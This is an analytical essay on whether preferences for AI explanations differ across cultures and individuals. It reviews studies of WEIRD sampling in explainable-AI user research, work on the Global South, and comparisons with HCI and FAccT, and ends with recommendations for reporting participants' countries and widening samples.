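Few researchers have compared how people in different countries respond to explanations from AI systems. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that few studies directly compare people's preferences about AI in general across cultures, and that most of the evidence is about attitudes and trust.

Said, Kang and Potinteu report the closest test in a conference abstract, *The Influence of Content and Explainability on the Perception of the AI Chatbot "ExplainitAI"*. They recruited 297 people in Germany and South Korea, using quotas to balance the samples, and had them use a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers varied the topic and one aspect of explainability, which they call "contextual information".

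Korean participants trusted the chatbot more, had a better experience with it and were more inclined to see AI as an opportunity. People trusted it less on publicly debated topics such as migration than on health or entertainment. The effects of country, topic and explanation also depended on one another. The direction of these interactions would be the most important result for Peters and Carman's argument, but the abstract doesn't give it.

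The difference in trust can't settle the matter. Suppose Koreans rate their trust at 4.0 with an internalist explanation and 4.2 with an externalist one, and Germans rate it at 3.3 and 3.5. The Koreans trust the system more in both cases, but the externalist version helps both groups equally. To support the argument, a study would have to find that it helps Koreans more. Higher Korean trust could also come from general attitudes, because people in Asian countries are more likely to regard AI as good for society, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*

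The study may also have been too small to measure anything but a large interaction reliably. It had at least three kinds of topic, two countries and presumably at least two explanation conditions, so if each participant saw only one combination, each combination would have had about 25 people. Contextual information is only one form an externalist explanation could take, and the study did not compare Peters and Carman's paired versions.

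Other recent work covers parts of the question:

- *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) had 634 people in the United States, Germany and Australia and 205 in China choose between AI systems with different traits, in medical, financial or educational settings. It measured which ethical principles people prefer in an AI system, rather than which kind of reason they want for a decision. The Chinese participants also came from a different recruitment platform, which could account for some differences between countries.
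- Maehigashi and Yamada, in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, tested explanations written in Japanese for recommended routes. An explanation increased trust and acceptance, but 300 characters did no better than 100. In a second experiment, people accepted the advice more with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50. This doesn't suggest an unlimited appetite for detail in Japan, but without participants from another country it can't show whether Japanese users want more detail than others do.
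- The Worldwide Universities Network (2026) announced an experiment in Asia, Europe, Oceania and North America. Participants will use a version of ChatGPT that shows how confident it is and why it gave an answer, and the researchers will study whether this leads to calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the answers are.

The planned experiment will cover far more of the world than the German-Korean one, but it uses a message about the system's confidence, which is a typical internalist explanation. The results could show whether such explanations work equally well in different regions. To show whether people in some regions would prefer a different kind, the experiment would also need an externalist version.

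### Differences between individuals

People may instead want different explanations mainly because of their own habits of thought, knowledge and circumstances, which vary widely within every country. *Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors* (Kopecka et al., 2024) tested this with imaginary AI agents in four scenarios, about diabetes, firefighting, pancakes and shopping. An agent could explain an action by citing a goal or a belief. For example, a kitchen robot might say that it went shopping because it wanted to make pancakes, or because it believed there were no eggs.

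People with a holistic thinking style, who pay more attention to context and relationships, tended to prefer explanations based on goals. Those with an analytic style, who focus on separate objects and rules, tended to prefer explanations based on beliefs. Preferences also varied with gender, religious belief, education and political party.

This result only partly fits Peters and Carman's argument. Their externalist examples often describe a system's "task", which sounds much like a goal. Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Systems of Thought*, argue that holistic thinking is more characteristic of East Asia and analytic thinking of the West, so East Asians might like such explanations more. However, goals and beliefs are both internal to an agent, so the choice between them does not show whether holistic thinkers would prefer a reason from outside the agent.

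Other research links responses to explanations with personal traits. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025) found in an experiment that openness and experience affected which form of explanation best helped people work with an AI to guess geographical locations. Ahn and colleagues (2025) also treat the value of an explanation as dependent on the person, the context and the explanation itself, using the example of a man denied a loan by an AI screening system. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* cites a study in which gender, age and education mattered more than national culture for attitudes to AI in general.

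Individual differences don't rule out cultural ones. If growing up in Korea makes people think more holistically, culture could affect their preferences through their style of thinking. Researchers can separate the two influences only by measuring both culture and thinking style. If thinking style fully explains preferences, Koreans and Germans who think equally holistically should prefer similar explanations. Peters and Carman similarly recommend that XAI researchers record several aspects of users' backgrounds, including nationality, home language and individualism, and test which best predicts their responses.

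If users could ask for the explanation they want, designers might not have to predict it from each user's country or personality. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, average trust was 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with one that added context and 4.22 with an interactive one. But higher trust isn't always better, especially for novices, who may find an explanation persuasive even when the decision is wrong.

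## Systematic reviews of who takes part in explainable AI studies

Few researchers have compared countries directly, but many have tested AI explanations on whoever they could recruit. Designers can use the results to decide what a system should tell its users. Peters and Carman reviewed 206 published user studies to find out where the participants came from and whether the researchers limited their conclusions to similar people.

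### Choosing and coding the studies

In July 2022, the reviewers searched two databases of published research, Scopus and Web of Science, and a preprint archive for papers that combined a term such as "explainable AI" with one such as "end user". They kept English-language user studies published since January 2012.

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 2,523 |
| Duplicates removed | 1,988 |
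| Titles and abstracts screened | 192 |
| Papers found through citations added | 206 |

The review excluded 1,796 papers during screening, of which 1,270 were technical or applied, such as papers that only introduced a new explanation method. Researchers were apparently far more likely to build or apply these methods than to test them on people. All but 11 of the 206 user studies were published in 2019 or later, so the review mostly covers about three and a half years of research.

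Peters and Carman each read every paper and answered the same yes-or-no questions about it. One question was whether its conclusions extended beyond the participants and the population they were recruited from. They labelled a paper "unrestricted" if it contained even one sentence about users, people or humans in general, and "restricted" otherwise. One such sentence was "human users tend to favor explanations about policy rather than about single actions", where a policy is a system's overall plan of action. The restricted version would say that "participants tended to favor" those explanations.

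To check their coding, they calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappas ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. Judging how broad a conclusion is can be difficult, so two people who knew nothing about the project also coded a quarter of the papers on that question. Their agreement with the original coding gave kappas of 0.66 and 0.74. If a new coder and the original coding both called 70% of papers unrestricted, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), and a kappa of 0.66 would mean they agreed on about 86%. That is good enough to estimate an overall percentage, but they would still disagree on about one paper in seven.

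### What the review found

| Finding | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showed no awareness that culture might affect the results | 193 of 206 | 93.7% |
| Considered explanations by social rules, context or social function | 7 of 206 | 3.4% |
| Gave no country or region for the participants | 99 of 206 | 48.1% |
| Had only WEIRD participants | 87 of 107 | 81.3% |
| Drew at least one unrestricted conclusion | 75 of 107 | 70.1% |

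The last two rows cover only the 107 papers that gave a country or region. Of these, 53 had participants from the United States, 13 from the United Kingdom and 12 from Germany. Five had participants from China, four from India and two from Japan. One gave the region as Africa without naming a country. Most of the papers (82) named only one country or region.

Only the seven papers in the second row considered externalist explanations. Peters and Carman report that a larger share, 14.6%, treated some external factor as relevant, but they also count interaction between the user and the system, such as follow-up questions. This interaction doesn't require an externalist explanation, because a user can ask follow-up questions about a list of feature scores without being told about a role or a norm.

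### The studies that gave no country

The 81.3% figure leaves out 99 of the 206 studies, which did not report their participants' backgrounds. If none of these 99 had only WEIRD participants, the share among all 206 would be 42%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. The next table gives the same limits for studies that both had only WEIRD participants and drew an unrestricted conclusion, the combination that worries Peters and Carman most. They did not analyse the conclusions of the 99 studies, so those conclusions could all be restricted or all be unrestricted.

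| Assumption about the 99 silent studies | Only WEIRD participants | Only WEIRD participants and an unrestricted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None fits the description | 42% | 31% |
| They resemble the other 107 | 81% | 59% |
| All fit the description | 90% | 79% |

It is fairly safe to say that most of the studies sampled only WEIRD populations, because only 17 of the 99 studies that did not report this would need to have done so. It is less certain that most studies also generalised from such samples, because 41 of the 99 would need to have done both.

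The true figures are probably well above the minimum. Of the 206 papers, 60 recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and Peters and Carman cite research that found 80% of its workers were in the United States. *How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) found that papers from the leading conference on human-computer interaction rarely gave participants' country when readers could assume it was the United States. If researchers in explainable AI have the same habit, the share of American participants could be even higher in studies that don't name a country than in those that do.

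### A bias towards the West or a general habit

Peters and Carman suggest that the broad conclusions may reflect a bias towards WEIRD populations, with researchers treating Western participants as representative of everyone. But researchers may simply write about "users" in general, wherever their participants live. The figures for different samples don't clearly favour either explanation.

| Participants | Papers with an unrestricted conclusion | Share |
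|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 63 of 87 | 72% |
| Only non-WEIRD | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| Mixed | 7 of 11 | 64% |

The share of studies that drew unrestricted conclusions is highest among WEIRD-only studies, as we would expect from a Western bias. But the other two groups have only 20 papers combined, so chance could easily explain the difference. If two more of the nine non-WEIRD studies had drawn unrestricted conclusions, that group would have the highest share, at 78%.

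Peters and Carman also found no significant relationship between the breadth of researchers' claims and the diversity of their samples, measured by either sample type (p = 0.51) or number of countries (p = 0.59). With so few mixed samples, the tests could have missed a moderate relationship. But an earlier study by the same pair found that the breadth of conclusions was only weakly related to the number of participants, which also seems to reflect a general habit of overstatement.

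If researchers everywhere write "users" when they mean their own participants, and most participants are WEIRD, then most published claims about "users" describe WEIRD people. But a habit shared by researchers everywhere would need a different remedy, because urging American researchers to think about other cultures would not stop researchers in India from also generalizing to everyone.

### How strict the coding was

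Classifying a whole paper as unrestricted because of one broad sentence probably raises the 70.1% figure. Peters and Carman defend this rule by arguing that authors revise a manuscript several times, so they believe any broad claim that remains. This argument is convincing for a claim in an abstract or conclusion, but less so for a stray sentence in an otherwise careful paper.

Some of the distinctions are also very fine. According to one paper, its pilot study revealed that "users are more interested in solutions to errors" than in why the errors happened. The suggested correction only changes "are" to "were". Few readers would have taken a pilot study as evidence about all people, and the past tense doesn't show where the participants lived.

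The 70.1% covers several kinds of overgeneralisation, not only cultural overgeneralisation. A paper could also receive the label for generalising from a few novices to all "non-experts", or from one task to every context.

A broad conclusion can also be justified. Peters and Carman accept that researchers may have had good reasons to think culture was irrelevant to their results, but argue that they should then have given those reasons. More than 90% of the papers didn't discuss the matter. Whether culture deserves a mention depends on how likely it is to change the result, since no paper lists every difference between people that researchers consider irrelevant, such as whether they are left-handed. The psychological evidence on explanations is mixed, but strong enough to suggest that culture is more likely to matter than handedness, especially in studies of trust or satisfaction.

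### What literature reviews passed on

Designers who don't have time to read 206 user studies may read a literature review instead. In September 2022, Peters and Carman searched for reviews of explainable AI user studies, found 130 records and kept 34 reviews after screening and following citations. They checked whether the reviewers had noticed the problems in the studies:

- 28 of the 34 reviews gave no indication that people's need for explanations might vary with culture.
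- 32 didn't comment on WEIRD sampling.
- 33 didn't mention that researchers might be overgeneralising.
- 28 drew unrestricted conclusions of their own.

The one review that warned against overgeneralising also contained claims about what "people" tend to do. Peters and Carman also count Mueller and colleagues' remark that people prefer complex explanations as an unrestricted conclusion, although the same page of that review notes clear cultural differences in this preference.

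Nearly half of the user studies gave no country, so reviewers couldn't report one for them. The reviewers could have noted that this information was missing, but almost none did.

### What the search and the labels left out

Peters and Carman excluded papers that weren't in English, and acknowledge that they may have missed recent work from non-Western institutions, especially in China, where AI research has grown quickly. If they missed Chinese-language studies of Chinese users, then researchers have tested a wider range of people than the review suggests, but those studies would be of little use to a designer who reads only English.

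Peters and Carman also used countries and regions to stand in for cultures, because the papers they reviewed rarely reported any other cultural information. As in research on language models, this hides variation within a country. They cite an analysis in which other groupings, such as ethnicity, explained little beyond what nationality did. That supports using countries to compare averages, but a particular sample may still not represent its country.

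The "mixed" label also needs care because it depends on which places a sample came from. A study of 95 Americans and five Indians would count as mixed, but five people are far too few to show whether an explanation works in India. The 11 mixed studies may therefore contain less evidence about non-WEIRD users than one might expect from their number.

### Explainable AI in the Global South

Okolo, Dell and Vashistha (2022), in *Making AI Explainable in the Global South*, looked for research on the regions that are mostly missing from user studies. Between August and October 2021, they searched three databases with 192 combinations of terms, pairing phrases such as "explainable AI" with phrases such as "developing countries", "farmers" and "Kenya". They found 208 papers and kept 16. Six were about India, five covered several countries, and the other five were about Africa, Brazil, Colombia,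 the Philippines and Kazakhstan.

Thirteen of the 16 papers were technical, and all 13 used at least some local data. For example, researchers mapped poverty in the Philippines from survey, social media and geographic data, and used an explanation method to measure how much each kind of data contributed. Such work can help make a model suit a country, but it doesn't show that anyone there understands the model's explanations.

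Only three of the 16 papers involved the intended users, and all three were about India:

- Researchers at IBM worked with a fashion house on a tool that forecast clothing sales. They consulted the designers and buyers who would use it, then surveyed them about its usefulness. It was the only one of the 16 systems that people had put into use.
- Okolo and others interviewed community health workers in rural India about how AI tools might fit into their work.
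- Another team modelled what influenced safe sex among female sex workers, using survey data from more than 10,000 of them. The team had not yet tested the model in the field.

The fashion house's designers and buyers are professionals in a commercial business, so even the one system in use provides little evidence of how a farmer or a patient would respond to an explanation. The interviews with health workers raised the more worrying possibility that a worker who knows little about AI might accept a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia because the system had explained it.

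Okolo and colleagues contrast the 16 papers in their review with about 18,000 on explainable AI that Google Scholar listed for the same three years. They screened the 16 by hand but did not screen the 18,000, which exaggerates the gap. It would surely still be very large if both sets had been screened equally strictly.

Their choice of search terms probably affected the results too. The only countries they included as terms were India, Kenya and South Africa, which may partly explain why India came first. Many of the other terms concerned poverty or development, such as "low-income" and "underserved". A study of bank customers in São Paulo or office workers in Lagos could easily have used none of these. Like Peters and Carman, they included only papers in English, which they suggest may be why they found so little on Central and South America.

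The two reviews also count different things, so their totals can't be added together or compared. Japan, for example, is usually classed as non-WEIRD but isn't part of the Global South, and a paper could be included in the Global South review even if it had no participants. In both reviews, however, user studies outside rich Western countries were rare.

### Why developers seldom test explanations

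A shortage of user studies could mean that researchers overlook people in the Global South, or that the AI systems built for them rarely include explanations. In *Explainable AI in Practice*, Okolo and Lin (2024) found some support for the second possibility. In May and June 2023, they interviewed 12 people who worked on AI for social causes in the Global South, such as detecting crop disease in Uganda or deciding who should receive humanitarian aid. Ten worked at least partly in universities, and three gave the United States as their home country.

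Eight of the 12 had put some of their work into use, but only three used explainable AI methods. The others said they lacked the expertise or computing power, didn't think their project needed explanations, or found the methods too much effort to add. A few said they used explainable AI but couldn't name a method, so Okolo and Lin counted them as non-users.

All 12 participants thought explanations would help them in their own work, for instance to find errors in a model. They were less sure that explanations would help their users. Two described how hard it was to explain a model's output to policymakers and bankers. One, who studied gender bias in translations of Ugandan languages, found that standard feature importance methods missed too much to show whether a translation was right.

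Several interviewees thought it was more important for users to understand the data than the model. One said people should know which data a system uses, and others saw no need for users to know its inner workings if the results made sense. This fits the idea that a list of internal factors isn't always the most useful explanation. But the interviewees were developers describing their users, and they attributed most of the users' difficulty to unfamiliarity with computers and data. An American farmer who had never used such a system might have the same trouble, so these interviews are weak evidence of a cultural difference.

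Okolo and Lin also argue that the pressure to publish leads developers to neglect users. They write that "many" of the interviewees who used explainable AI did so mainly to help publish their papers. But only three interviewees used it, and the detailed results describe just one who saw help with publishing as its main benefit. The pressure is plausible, but 12 interviews can't show how common it is.

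### Comparison with nearby fields

Research on human-computer interaction and human-robot interaction also relies on WEIRD participants. Linxen and colleagues found that 1,102 of 1,507 participant samples (73%) in human-computer interaction papers were Western, though one paper can have several samples. In human-robot interaction, 75% of the reported study locations were WEIRD, but most studies didn't report a location. Peters and Carman mistakenly describe both figures as shares of papers that tested only WEIRD populations, and conclude from them that the problem may be worse in explainable AI.

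Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs*, offer a better comparison. They studied FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI, and recalculated the human-computer interaction figures by paper. The table covers only papers for which the reviewers could identify participants' countries or regions.

| Field | Years | Papers | Only Western or WEIRD | Only non-Western or non-WEIRD | Mixed |
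|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI user studies | 2012–2022 | 107 | 81.3% | 8.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-computer interaction conference | 2016–2020 | 1,076 | 75.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| FAccT conference | 2018–2022 | 128 | 84.4% | 7.0% | 8.6% |

The difference between 81.3% and 75.9% is too small to show that explainable AI is worse. With 107 papers, the explainable AI figure could be off by about seven points in either direction by chance. The next column gives stronger evidence of a difference, since studies with only non-WEIRD participants were less than half as common in explainable AI as in human-computer interaction. However, the definitions aren't identical. The two conference reviews classed countries as Western using Samuel Huntington's theory of civilisations, and added all European Union members.

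The FAccT figure also includes people who appear only as records in a dataset. In 70% of the papers, the researchers recruited nobody and only reused existing datasets, most often American census records on income, American records on reoffending and German credit records. Nobody in these datasets was asked what they thought of an AI system, though a skewed dataset can still make a fairness test misleading for other countries. Septiandri and colleagues credit researchers who collected their own data for what diversity there was, but the paper's own test found no statistically significant difference in how Western the collected and reused data were.

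Human-computer interaction papers also often fail to report participants' countries. Linxen and colleagues could identify the country for only 39% of the papers with human participants, even after inferring some from phrases such as "local university". By comparison, the 52% in explainable AI isn't especially bad.

In human-computer interaction research, the share of non-Western samples rose from 16% in 2016 to 30% in 2020, although most of the rise came in the first year and the share fell back in 2018. The share of American samples fell from 44% in 2018 to 25% in 2020. The explainable AI studies, most of which date from 2019 or later, were still overwhelmingly WEIRD when human-computer interaction had become somewhat less so.

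### Reviews since 2022

The count of explainable AI studies ends in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Since then, far more people have received explanations from AI systems, often as ordinary sentences in their own language. The participants in user studies may also have changed, but finding out would require a newer review that records their countries.

Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) reviewed 146 papers on how systems present explanations to people in *Explanation User Interfaces*. They asked what influences the design of these interfaces, which explanation methods the interfaces use, how researchers evaluate them and what guidance designers can follow. None of these questions concerns where participants came from. They stress that designers should understand who will use a system, where and for what purpose, and recording participants' countries would have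 been a natural part of that.

Their inclusion rules could also affect which regions appear. They accepted only English-language papers, favoured highly ranked conferences and journals, and left out workshop proposals, posters and demonstration papers. Of the 16 papers on the Global South, five came from workshops and one was a preprint. Favouring prestigious venues can exclude early work from places where the field is new, though it may be a sensible check on quality.

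There are some signs of change, such as the experiment with German and Korean users and the planned one on four continents. But a few international studies don't show that the overall balance has shifted, since there could still be hundreds of American ones. A useful update would repeat the 2022 search with the same coding rules and report the results by year.

### Better reporting and broader samples

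The easiest improvement is for papers to state where participants live, which takes one sentence. If all 206 papers had done so, nobody would need to guess whether the WEIRD-only share was 42% or 90%. Linxen and colleagues suggest that conferences ask for this information in their paper templates and submission forms, which would also let software track it over time.

Peters and Carman recommend that researchers who don't report participants' backgrounds add a statement of constraints on generality, which names the population that a study represents and gives the reasons for thinking so. Here is an invented example for a study of loan decisions: "We recruited 150 adults in the United States online. We expect the result to hold for other Americans who apply for loans on websites. We don't know whether it holds where people usually deal with a bank clerk." Peters and Carman also recommend the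 past tense and phrases such as "US users" and "many participants", but a reader in Kenya could learn much more from a statement like this than from a change of tense.

These statements would also help if researchers tend to overgeneralise wherever they work, because the statements apply equally to studies in the United States and Japan. Authors might paste the same sentence into every paper, but a statement is useful only if they specify which differences might matter for that particular result.

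Better reporting doesn't change who takes part. Peters and Carman suggest recruiting through Prolific, a paid research platform with a more varied pool than Mechanical Turk, or LabintheWild, a site designed to reach people outside the usual samples. Only 19 of the 206 papers had used Prolific. Online recruitment can widen the range of nationalities but still misses people without internet access, whom Linxen and colleagues put at 49% of the world's population. Samples also skew towards people with some university education, who made up about 70% of participants in the human-computer interaction papers that described education in enough detail.

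Adding countries doesn't always improve a study. Suppose 200 people rate their trust in a system from 1 to 5, and ratings within each country have a standard deviation of 1. With ten people from each of 20 countries, each country's average would be uncertain by about ±0.6 points. With 100 people from each of two countries, the uncertainty would fall to about ±0.2. The second sample covers fewer countries but is much better for finding out whether an explanation works differently in two places. Linxen and colleagues see great value in studies of one group in one country, as long as researchers are clear about whom they studied, and don't want every study to be international.

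Who carries out the research may affect who takes part more than the choice of recruitment website does. In 81% of the human-computer interaction papers with known countries, participants came from the same country as at least one author's institution. Five of the six papers on India in the Global South review had authors based in India. Septiandri and colleagues found that papers with authors from several countries were less likely to have only Western participants, although the pattern was clearer in human-computer interaction than at FAccT. This doesn't prove that international teams cause broader sampling, since researchers who already plan a study abroad may look for partners there.

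Several of the reviews therefore recommend collaboration between countries and a wider range of peer reviewers. Linxen and colleagues propose at least one non-Western reviewer for each paper, and warn Western researchers against treating foreign colleagues merely as a way to reach participants. Money is also an obstacle. Okolo and colleagues point out that the only system in use came from IBM, which could afford to test it. They add that AI conferences often reward better benchmark scores over work with real users. A researcher who spends months with health workers in rural India may therefore have less to publish than one who improves a model's accuracy.
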